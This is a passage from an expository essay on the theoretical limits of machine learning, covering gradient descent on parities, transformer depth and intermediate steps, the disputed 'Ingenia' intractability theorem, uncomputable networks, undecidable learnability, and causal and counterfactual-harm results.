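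For the 50-bit example with very large batches, the last factor is about 0.003. If $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$ is 10, accuracy can't exceed 53%. If $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$ is above about 160, the bound exceeds 100% and excludes nothing. The theorem is more powerful for long inputs. If the number of secret bits grows with the input length, cross-predictability falls faster than any polynomial, while $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$ grows at most polynomially as long as the network, the number of steps and the other settings do too. Abbe and Sandon conclude that under these conditions, full gradient descent can learn random products of $k$ bits only if $k$ stays constant as the inputs get longer.

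The noise this result requires can be exponentially small for parities over random sets of positions. With $n$ bits, a variance of $2^{-n/10}$ is enough to keep a polynomial-size network from learning the parity for up to $2^{n/10}$ steps, once $n$ is large. Noise that small in the labels would not prevent someone from finding the parity by solving the equations, so the failure is due to gradient descent.

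In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) generated pictures of 13 × 13 squares, coloured each square black with probability 1/2, and labelled each picture by whether the number of black squares was odd. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 pictures. It learned the labels of all its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. An equation-solver could identify the relevant squares among the 169 from far fewer pictures. The experiment used only one small network, and the labels depended on every square rather than a secret subset, though Abbe and Sandon argue that starting from random weights makes the two tasks equally hard.

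They don't expect the same trouble with photographs. Which objects a picture shows is correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably already computes something slightly related to the colour of that pixel, so training can build on that correlation. This is an intuition and not a theorem, but it fits the fact that networks do learn to classify images.

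### A starting network that can learn whatever is learnable

The factor $(1/m + \mathrm{CP})^{1/4}$ is no longer small when $m = 1$, which means the computer updates the parameters after every example. Abbe and Sandon prove that the limit then no longer applies. If some algorithm learns a collection of functions with accuracy $\alpha$, using polynomially many examples and polynomial time, then single-example gradient descent can train some network of polynomial size, with specially chosen starting parameters, to accuracy $\alpha$ minus an amount that vanishes as the inputs get longer. The result includes parities and still holds with a small amount of noise.

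The starting network is built to work as a computer. Some of its weights act as memory and the rest of the network acts as circuitry, and each gradient step changes the memory as the imitated algorithm would have changed its own. The method needs to train on one example at a time so that the weights can record the details of each, because averaging would mix those details together first. The builder doesn't need to know the secret function. For any given limits on the number of examples and the time spent on each, one starting network works for every collection of functions that is learnable within them.

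In practice, developers start from random parameters, average over batches, and choose architectures to suit the data rather than to simulate a particular learning algorithm. Abbe and Sandon say there may be no practical reason to run a learning algorithm through gradient descent when one could run it directly. They also show that the construction is delicate. With randomly perturbed starting weights, noise at each step and small steps, single-example descent fails on parities too, provided that small changes in the weights don't abruptly change the network's behaviour. They conjecture that with ordinary random starting weights, it fails even without added noise.

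The theorem still refutes the common claim that deep learning in general cannot learn something that another efficient algorithm can. Any proof of such a limit has to specify the starting parameters, batch sizes and noise it assumes. But the construction only imitates existing algorithms, so it doesn't help with concepts that no efficient algorithm can learn.

### Answering at once and working in steps

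Universal approximation holds for a fixed number of inputs, but language models read texts of any length. Nearly all of them are *transformers*, networks in which each layer lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, and the number of layers is fixed. The model therefore computes its next word in the same number of consecutive stages, however long the text is.

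William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that if the precision of a fixed-depth transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, then everything it computes in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can count. Parity is in TC⁰, but tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps is not, unless TC⁰ equals a seemingly larger class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt. Training can't remove this limit, because it restricts what the network can represent.

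Writing out intermediate steps does remove this limit. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass, so the number of consecutive stages grows with the length of the answer. With the cups, the model can write down their order after each swap and handle one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers allowed polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. Adding layers is an alternative. In 2025 they showed that a transformer can handle tasks like the cups in one pass if its depth grows slowly, with the logarithm of the input's length.

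Intermediate steps also change what training can find. To compute the parity of ten secret bits, one can multiply two of them, multiply the result by a third, and so on for nine products. If the training data include those products, the network only has to find which two items to multiply at each stage, out of fewer than 2,000 pairs, instead of searching through ten billion sets of positions. A wrong guess about a later stage doesn't affect an earlier one. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2025 that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update when it is trained with correct intermediate products, while training on final answers alone takes a very large number of updates.

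Nirmit Joshi and colleagues, also in 2025, studied learners that apply one fixed rule repeatedly, as a language model does. When the examples show every step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps. They also described a simple class of rules that can express any computation when repeated, and that a computer can learn efficiently from such examples. This result is closer to practice than Abbe and Sandon's specially built network because it relies on the training data rather than the starting weights.

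But someone has to supply the steps, or the model has to discover them. In post-training, developers often reward only a correct final answer. Yuval Ran-Milo and colleagues proved in 2026 that such rewards can teach a one-layer transformer to follow a path through a network of points by writing down each point in turn, but only if enough of the training problems are short. With long problems alone, the model almost never finds a right answer, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. These theorems describe small transformers on artificial tasks. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a model can't learn to work out an answer just because it can't give one at once.

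### The Ingenia theorem

Parities are artificial, but in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue more ambitiously that learning from data to behave like a human is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect recordings of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented.

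A situation $s$ is a string of up to $n$ bits. Out of a set $B$ of possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains the ones a human might show in that situation. Dr. Ingenia must find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would pass as human. If people might give five of 100 possible replies, the fraction is 5%. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Dr. Ingenia's probability of success may also shrink, subject to the same kind of limit. These demands are deliberately low, since a proof that meeting them is intractable would seem to cover anything harder.

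The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide, given labelled examples from an unknown source, whether a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions about complexity.

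Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method. We could run it several times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and keep the best one. The labels would be predictable if and only if that program clearly beat guessing. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara's result rules out, so Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately, and that apparent likeness disappears under rigorous testing. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because an efficient way to make and join the pieces would also be an efficient way to make the whole.

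Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof gives Dr. Ingenia's method data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that works on human behaviour could fail on those data. The contradiction follows only if the method must succeed on every source that a computer can sample in polynomial time, and the theorem then reduces to the well-known result that no efficient method learns everything.

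Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about humans. One could therefore replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" and "prove" that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, although networks have done it since 2012. One could even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

This objection is decisive against the main claim. The theorem shows only that every efficient learner fails on some source, which may differ from learner to learner, whereas van Rooij and colleagues need human behaviour to be a source on which every efficient learner fails. The low threshold for success doesn't close this gap, because the theorem still demands success on every source. And on one kind of human behaviour, writing, even GPT-2 Small predicts far better than uniform guessing and meets the threshold at the lengths people have tested.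 Measurements at particular lengths can't refute a claim about growing $n$, but they do undercut the claim that existing systems fail to approximate people at all.

Guerzhoy considers the most promising way to repair the proof, which relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms, including ones whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Some human behaviour would then be provably hard to predict. But people do long calculations on paper, and if the data include that written work, learning may become much easier, for the same reason that intermediate products help with parity. If the data leave out a secret key, the learner will certainly fail to predict the result, but this is uninteresting because other people couldn't predict it either. Any repair would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to allow for learners whose inductive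 bias happens to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

In the later paper on sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy also argues that if no physical process could efficiently produce beings with human-level language, our own existence would be an exponentially improbable accident, unless P = NP. This argument counts against the broad claim that making minds is intractable, but it doesn't show whether learning from recorded behaviour is an efficient way to make one, since evolution didn't use recordings.

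Guerzhoy notes that the original paper and van Rooij's public comments both treat it as significant that the sources are not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample them in polynomial time. That restriction still allows endless sources that resemble nothing people do, including ones that produce strings no human would ever write. Guerzhoy's reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the same year that Radboud University publicised, van Rooij and Guest repeated that AI systems are decoys, citing the 2024 paper.

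## When no algorithm can find the network or decide what is learnable

Gradient descent has trouble with parity functions, but other algorithms learn them easily. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) proves that for some other problems, a good network exists that no algorithm can find.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

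Their problems resemble ones in medical imaging. To save time, an MRI scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. If $x$ is the image and the matrix $A$ describes the scanner, the measurements are roughly $y = Ax$, and infinitely many images fit the same $y$. A common way to choose among them is to minimise

$$\lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2.$$

The first term sums the absolute values of the entries of $x$, which favours images with few nonzero entries. The second measures how badly $x$ fits the measurements. The network must take in $y$ and output the minimiser.

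An algorithm that builds such a network can't read $A$ and $y$ exactly, because their entries may have infinitely many digits, but it can ask for as many digits as it likes. Even so, for every whole number $K$ above 2 there is a class of these problems with the following properties:

- No algorithm can produce a network that is correct to $K$ digits for every problem in the class. An algorithm that makes random choices can't do it with probability above 1/2.
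- Some algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits, but any algorithm that does so may need arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-2$ digits from a single training example.

A much smaller problem shows how this can happen. Suppose we want to minimise $|x_1| + |x_2|$ subject to $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both very close to 1. The solution is almost exactly (1, 0) if $a_1$ is larger and (0, 1) if $a_2$ is larger. If they are equal, any point on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a solution. An algorithm that keeps reading zeros after "1." in both numbers must stop and answer at some point, since both might be exactly 1. But a later digit could make either number larger. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about 1.4 apart, so any answer is at least 0.7 away from one of them, and choosing between them by tossing a coin gives the right one only half the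 time.

If the numbers are guaranteed to differ, the algorithm can keep reading until it finds the difference, but there is no limit to how long this could take. If an error of 1.5 is acceptable, it can answer immediately. The theorem's classes have all three kinds of behaviour at different levels of accuracy.

In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Hansen compares the result to Turing's argument about problems that computers can't solve. But according to the preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the barrier would remain even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. In the example with two numbers, this is because the digits read so far don't contain the answer, and more computing power doesn't supply the missing information, just as it wouldn't for the sum of two dice.

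The theorem shows only that every algorithm fails on some problem in the class. No single problem makes every algorithm fail, because for each problem there is an algorithm that prints the right network.

### The experiment, and problems without the barrier

Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the theorem on problems with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements, using 8,000 training samples. They tested LISTA, a trained network modelled on a standard iterative method, and their own FIRENETs, which an algorithm constructs from the problem's description. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, gives the errors for three classes of problems:

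| $K$ | Largest error allowed for $K$ digits | LISTA's error | FIRENET's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Every error in the table is small enough for $K-1$ digits of accuracy but too large for $K$. Making the input data about a million times more precise hardly changed the results. The experiment tested only two kinds of network, so the claim that every algorithm fails rests on the proof. The barrier can matter very little in practice, since the error in the last row, three millionths, would be invisible in a medical image.

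Many imaging problems do not have this barrier. Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that computes stable and accurate FIRENETs under conditions that MRI typically meets. The error shrinks exponentially as layers are added, down to a level set by the noise and by how well the image fits the assumed type. The main condition is that two very different images of the assumed type never produce nearly the same measurements.

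AUTOMAP, a network for reconstructing MRI scans, produced badly deformed images after tiny changes to its input. A FIRENET remained stable on the same image with the same scanner matrix, so the theorem does not explain AUTOMAP's failure there. Stability alone doesn't make a network reliable, though. Another network became stable after training with noisy data, but it almost erased a detail that was unlike anything in its training images and could, in a hospital, be a tumour.

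Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić showed in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) that, for many simple classification problems, any training procedure that keeps the network's architecture fixed produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable ones exist. Their result leaves open whether a procedure that adapts the architecture could do better.

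### Choosing an advertisement for unknown visitors

Whether a class of concepts is learnable can also be impossible to settle. In *Learnability can be undecidable*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues consider a website owner choosing an advertisement. The owner knows which people each advertisement appeals to, but not who will visit. The task is to use a sample of visitors to choose an advertisement whose audience makes up nearly the largest possible share of visits. They call this "estimating the maximum". With a finite number of advertisements, the owner can pick the one that appeals to most of the sample, and an argument like the one for finite classes shows how large the sample must be.

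The theorem is about an idealised version of this problem. The possible visitors are the real numbers between 0 and 1, and there is one advertisement for every finite set of visitors. Visits are spread in unknown proportions over a list of these numbers, which may be infinite. The owner succeeds if, with probability at least 2/3, the chosen advertisement covers at least 2/3 of visits. Choosing the advertisement for exactly the people in the sample doesn't work, because if a million people visit equally often, a sample of 100 covers at most 0.01% of visits.

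If the possible visitors were numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the owner could choose the advertisement for everyone up to the highest number in the sample. With $m$ visitors in the sample, the probability that the next visitor has a higher number than all of them is at most $1/(m+1)$. Eight visitors are therefore enough, because the average share of visits missed is then at most 1/9, so the owner misses a third or more at most one time in three. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, compares this to estimating how many tanks Germany had built in the Second World War from the highest serial number on a captured tank.

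The real numbers can't be numbered this way, because no list contains them all. Set theorists call the size of an endless list $\aleph_0$, the next larger infinite size $\aleph_1$, and so on. Suppose there are $\aleph_1$ real numbers. They can then be arranged, though not in their usual order, so that the numbers before any given one can be listed. The owner finds the sample member that comes last in this arrangement and lists everything before it. The owner then chooses that member, along with everyone on the list up to the sample member furthest down it. Two members of the sample now determine the advertisement, so the average share missed is at most $2/(m+1)$, and 17 visitors are enough.

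Each larger size requires one more member. If the set of real numbers is larger than every $\aleph_k$ with finite $k$, no fixed number of members is enough. *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) proved that learning is then impossible. The class is therefore learnable exactly when the set of real numbers is smaller than $\aleph_\omega$, the first size above every $\aleph_k$ with finite $k$.

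ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory, doesn't determine the size of the continuum. If the axioms are consistent, they allow it to have size $\aleph_1$ or to be larger than $\aleph_\omega$. So they can neither prove nor refute that the owner's problem is learnable. It also follows that no measure like VC dimension, whose lower bounds can be confirmed with finitely many points and rules, can determine which classes are learnable in this general setting.

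Taylor calls such a statement "independent" of the axioms and reserves "undecidable" for Turing's sense. The difference matters because a single yes-or-no question can be independent but can't be undecidable in Turing's sense. The University of Waterloo (2019) announced that no mathematical method could ever determine whether an AI tool could handle a given task in this model. That claim is too broad, since the theorem is about one particular class, and the version with numbered visitors is easy to settle.

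Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, objects that the learner in the theorem can be an arbitrary mathematical function. Rearranging the real numbers relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that such an arrangement exists but gives no way to construct one. Hart proves that no learner for this problem is Borel measurable, a mild regularity condition, and concludes that the original title should have been "EMX-learning is impossible" (EMX stands for "estimating the maximum"). If the visitors are fractions instead of real numbers, they can be listed, and the difficulty disappears.

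### No program can judge every class

*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) shows that no program can always tell from a class's description whether the class is learnable. The proof uses only whole numbers and ordinary PAC learning. From any program $M$, Caro constructs a class of concepts that is learnable if and only if $M$ stops. A concept in the class can give the number $n$ either label if $M$ is still running after $n$ steps, but must label it "no" if $M$ has stopped. If $M$ stops after 500 steps, only about 500 labels can vary, so the VC dimension is finite and the class is learnable. If $M$ never stops, the class shatters arbitrarily large sets and isn't learnable. A program that could decide learnability would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

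This is undecidability in Turing's sense, unlike the advertisement theorem. A class is still PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, but no program can determine for every class whether that dimension is finite.

Caro also defines a class whose learnability is independent of a given formal system, such as ZFC. The class contains only the concept "always no" if the system is consistent, and is unlearnable otherwise. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the class is learnable. Yet if the system is consistent, a learner needs no examples, because the class contains only one concept.

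### Learning from positive examples only

Hospital records list confirmed cases of an illness but rarely show that someone doesn't have it. Similarly, a file of incident reports might contain only harmful acts. A rule that labels every act harmful fits such a file perfectly, so the learner has to avoid false alarms without seeing any harmless acts.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies this problem for learners that must choose a concept from the given class. Its example has an enormous set $A$ and an infinite list of extra points called markers. Each concept is either a single point or all of $A$ plus one marker. After seeing two points of $A$, the learner knows that the concept contains all of $A$, but may not know which marker it contains. If the learner always guesses the same marker, it will do badly whenever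 that marker is wrong and comes up often. If it chooses at random among 100 markers, it includes any particular wrong one only 1% of the time.

A deterministic learner can sometimes use the randomness of the sample in place of random choices. If $A$ is no larger than the continuum, the learner can match the points of $A$ to real numbers and let the way the sample splits around a threshold determine the marker. If $A$ is large enough, for any deterministic learner and any sample size there is an infinite part of $A$ on which the learner fails. On samples of distinct points from that part, it either always outputs a one-point concept, which misses most of the positive cases when they are spread over many points, or always guesses the same marker, which may be wrong. When $A$ has size $\aleph_\omega$, ZFC can't settle whether deterministic learning is possible, even though the class has a VC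 dimension of only two.

The result has little bearing on practical training, which uses random numbers freely. The theorem even has to assume that the learner cannot see the order of the examples, because the learner could use that order as a source of random choices. For every set of inputs that can be listed, three conditions determine exactly which classes are learnable this way.

### When the learner must be a program

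Ben-David and colleagues attributed the advertisement result to defining learnability by the existence of a learning function rather than an algorithm. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) studies a 2020 definition by Agarwal and colleagues that requires the learner to be an algorithm and its possible inputs to be listable.

Under this definition, finite VC dimension does not guarantee that a class is learnable. Suppose concept $i$ always contains the number $2i$, and also contains $2i+1$ if program $i$ stops when given its own number. A learner that sees only the example "$2i$, yes" must output concept $i$, because no other concept in the class contains $2i$. Its output would then reveal whether program $i$ stops, so no program can learn this class while always choosing a rule from it. If the learner may instead use rules outside the class,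 it can output any set of up to two numbers and never has to guess whether a program stops.

Sterkenburg shows that letting a program output rules outside the class doesn't always help. No program can learn one class even this way, although the class has finite VC dimension and a description that a program can check. Requiring an algorithm doesn't make learnability decidable either. If a definition with this requirement makes some of the classes in question learnable and others not, no program can sort them all correctly. There are also infinitely many classes that ZFC can prove neither learnable nor unlearnable, provided that everything it proves about whole numbers is true. The known examples are contrived, however. In Taylor's, the concepts depend on whether a program unrelated to the learning task stops.

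### Finite inputs and limited precision

An image file and a neural network each have a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many possibilities for either. If only finitely many people could visit the website, the owner could choose the advertisement for all of them, and the size of the continuum would not matter. Every class of concepts on finitely many inputs also has finite VC dimension, so the answer to Caro's question is always "yes".

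But that answer is of little use. By the formula for finite classes, about 3.7 billion examples are enough for the CIFAR-10 network, which has $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ possible settings, to reach an error of 1%, but the dataset has only 50,000 training images. The formula also assumes that one of the settings labels everything correctly and that training finds a setting that fits the examples. Calculating VC dimension can also take a lot of computation. Caro cites a proof that for classes described by circuits of polynomial size, the calculation is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

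Limited precision doesn't remove the difficulty that Colbrook and colleagues found. A computer that stores both $a_1$ and $a_2$ as 1.0000000 can solve the stored problem exactly, but its answer may be far from the solution for the true numbers. Measurement errors in a scanner have the same effect, however many digits the computer keeps.

How much this matters depends on the task. In the two-number problem, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are far apart but give almost the same value of $|x_1| + |x_2|$, so an algorithm can easily find an answer that is nearly as good as the best. A care robot choosing between two almost equally safe doses can give either one. But a radiologist can't accept just any image that scores nearly as well as the best, because it may show a different brain from the patient's.

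## Learning what actions cause

A care robot could recognise harm perfectly and still not know how to prevent it. Suppose that, in a nursing home's records, the patients who fell in the morning are exactly those who took a sedative the night before. The robot can then predict falls without error, but it can't tell from the records whether withholding sedatives would prevent any.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

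Let X be 1 if a patient took a sedative and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient fell. X and Y always agree, and each is 1 in half of the cases. X may cause Y, with the nurses giving sedatives at random and the drug making patients fall. Or a hidden factor may cause both. Suppose half of the patients have an infection that makes them unsteady, so they fall. The infection also makes them restless, so the nurses sedate them, but the sedative has no effect on falls.

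| | Sedative and fall in the records | Neither in the records | Falls if everyone gets a sedative | Falls if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| A hidden infection causes both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The records look the same either way, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Even finding that all the patients who fell had an infection wouldn't rule out the sedative as the cause, because the infection might have led the nurses to give a sedative that then caused the fall. Someone has to change how patients are chosen for sedatives, for example by tossing a coin, as in a randomised trial.

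The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out with their notation:

- Seeing, $P(y \mid x)$: how common are falls among patients who took a sedative?
- Doing, $P(y \mid do(x))$: how common would falls be if someone gave patients a sedative regardless of the usual reasons?
- Imagining, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$: would this patient, who took a sedative and fell, have stayed upright without it?

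*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that answers at a higher level determine those below it, since merely observing amounts to an intervention that changes nothing. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the reverse almost never holds, a result called the *causal hierarchy theorem*. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes it as the result that, for almost all causal models, observations fail to determine the answers at the higher levels. Exceptions exist, but a model with randomly chosen probabilities has no chance of being one. The theorem implies that observations leave some questions about actions unanswered, though not necessarily all of them.

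Extra assumptions can make it possible to predict the effects of interventions from observations. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information is missing without them. For some systems of $n$ yes-or-no variables, a few bits describe all the observations, but the further information needed to predict the effects of interventions grows in proportion to $n^2$. The observations are enough if we know which variables directly affect which, every combination of values has some chance of occurring, and no hidden factor affects several variables at once. This knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the observations.

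The theorem shows that a model can't learn what sedatives do from ward records alone, however large the model or the number of records. But a language model's training text also includes reports of randomised trials, which go beyond the first level, so the theorem doesn't rule out a language model learning what sedatives do.

### Why harm is a counterfactual

Randomised trials answer questions about doing, but avoiding harm can require the third level. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. For every 100 patients, the expected results are:

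| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Recover in total | 80 | 80 |

In a trial, 80% of patients would recover with either treatment and 50% without, so the results couldn't distinguish the two treatments. Given only those percentages, anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100 could die because of the treatment. Nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, so the actual number has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works, perhaps from post-mortems that distinguish poisoning from disease.

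The paper's definition follows the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Let $U$ be how well off the person is. The expected harm of an action is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\right],$$

where $U_{\text{default}}$ is how well off the same person would have been if the agent had taken some default action. With no treatment as the default, and survival counting as 1 and death as 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The choice of default matters. If a robot watches a patient choke, it causes no harm compared with doing nothing, but a great deal compared with what a competent nurse would do.

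An agent that optimises outcomes alone chooses actions by a score $J$ that depends on the action, the circumstances and what happens afterwards. Such a score could penalise deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, which would make the agent prefer treatment 1. If the two treatments swapped mechanisms, treatment 1 would become the one that kills, but the recovery rates would all stay the same. The agent would therefore still prefer treatment 1, which would now be the wrong choice.

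Richens and colleagues prove that for any such score, there is a shift in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the score can result in a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the shift. An action is needlessly harmful if it causes more expected harm than some alternative that is at least as good for the person overall. The theorem needs only the mild condition that the person's preferences among the default and two other actions depend partly on the outcome.

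This result has the weaker of the two logical forms. It shows only that each score fails after some shift, and that shift may never happen. It also counts a score as harmful even if the score only rates the harmful action equal to a better one. The remedy is to subtract a penalty for expected harm from the person's expected well-being. An agent that does this never chooses a needlessly harmful action, but it has to know the causal model, which outcome data don't supply.

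The penalty can make a practical difference. In a model fitted to trial data on the drug aripiprazole, lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. Harm here meant worse symptoms than without the drug, so it didn't include side effects.

Philosophers have found problem cases for the simple definition. If a robot gives a patient an overdose that a nurse would otherwise have given, the patient is no worse off than by default, so the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more elaborate definition that follows particular causal paths. A rival definition counts an action as harmful only if the outcome falls below a set level of well-being and another action would have led to a better outcome. They object that this definition sometimes classes harmless actions as harmful and is intractable for all but simple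 models. The dispute doesn't affect the example of the two treatments, because doctors have good reason to prefer the first on almost any account of harm.

### What a capable agent must have learned

These results limit what can be learned from data. Two other theorems show that an agent with certain abilities must also have certain knowledge.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is about agents that cope with many kinds of distribution shift. Suppose an agent wins a prize for guessing correctly whether a patient will fall. The staff announce that, with probability $p$, they will give the patient a sedative whatever the patient's condition, and otherwise keep the patient in bed, where no fall can happen. If the sedative leads to a fall with probability $r$, the overall chance of a fall is $pr$, so the agent should guess "fall" only when $pr$ is above 1/2.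 An observer can vary $p$ to find where the agent's guess switches. A switch at $p = 1/2$ means $r = 1$, so the sedative causes falls. A switch at $p = 2/3$ means $r = 3/4$. If the hidden infection is responsible, $r = 1/2$, and the agent never has a reason to guess "fall".

The proof uses many such questions to reconstruct every part of the causal model that affects the agent's success. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links.

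The result rests on strong assumptions. The agent must do well after every change that resets or relabels the value of a variable independently of the others, including variables it can't observe, and after every random mixture of such changes. The result covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the facts, provided the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, as when a program classifies scans. It doesn't cover a care robot, whose actions influence its patients, but Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases.

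The theorem doesn't cover where the causal knowledge comes from. Combined with the causal hierarchy theorem, it implies that no training method can guarantee an agent that adapts this widely if the training data don't determine the causal model.

The other theorem concerns an agent's own actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue goals with several steps, such as "fetch the chart, then find the nurse". A *world model* is an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions. Here it consists of the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another state.

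Suppose a robot must commit, by its first move, to one of two goals: that a stiff door opens at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or that it opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot commits to the likelier goal. If its choice switches when $k$ is about 30, the door must open on about 30% of pushes. If the agent's chance of reaching any goal with up to $n$ steps is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, someone who can set it goals and watch its choices can estimate every $P$ with an error of at most

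$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 7 percentage points when $n$ is 100 and 2 points when $n$ is 1,000. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model, and nobody can extract one from its choices.

In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires the agent to succeed at far fewer goals. Both versions require a finite number of states, fixed rules, and a route from every state to every other.

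A world model of this kind may still leave out causes. It can predict that an infection and a fall will follow a certain action without representing whether one causes the other. An agent could reach every goal in the nursing home as it is now and still fail when a new antibiotic changes the course of the infection. Both theorems show only that an observer could recover the information from the agent's choices. The agent might not use anything like a model when it plans.

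### Tests on trained networks

Good predictions are much weaker evidence of a world model than success at many goals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. A system that had learned Newton's laws should need only a few examples to do this, but the transformer did it poorly. When they searched for a formula that matched its outputs, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on a planet's mass. The same search found the correct law when applied to a learner that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

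Networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. When the researchers then trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the legal next moves on its board were frequently the same as on the real one. Predicting moves had required only information about which moves were legal.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. They instead gave a transformer exact coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With 100 past positions as input, the transformer's internal activity encoded the forces only roughly but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly,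 which is in effect Kepler's description of orbits. With only two past positions, it encoded the forces almost perfectly, as in Newton's description.

This refutes the idea that transformers can't learn forces. But the researchers chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more. The network with the longer history predicted better without learning the forces, so training for accurate prediction would favour it. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network would apply the forces to a new task, while Liu and colleagues only measured whether the forces could be read off from inside the network.

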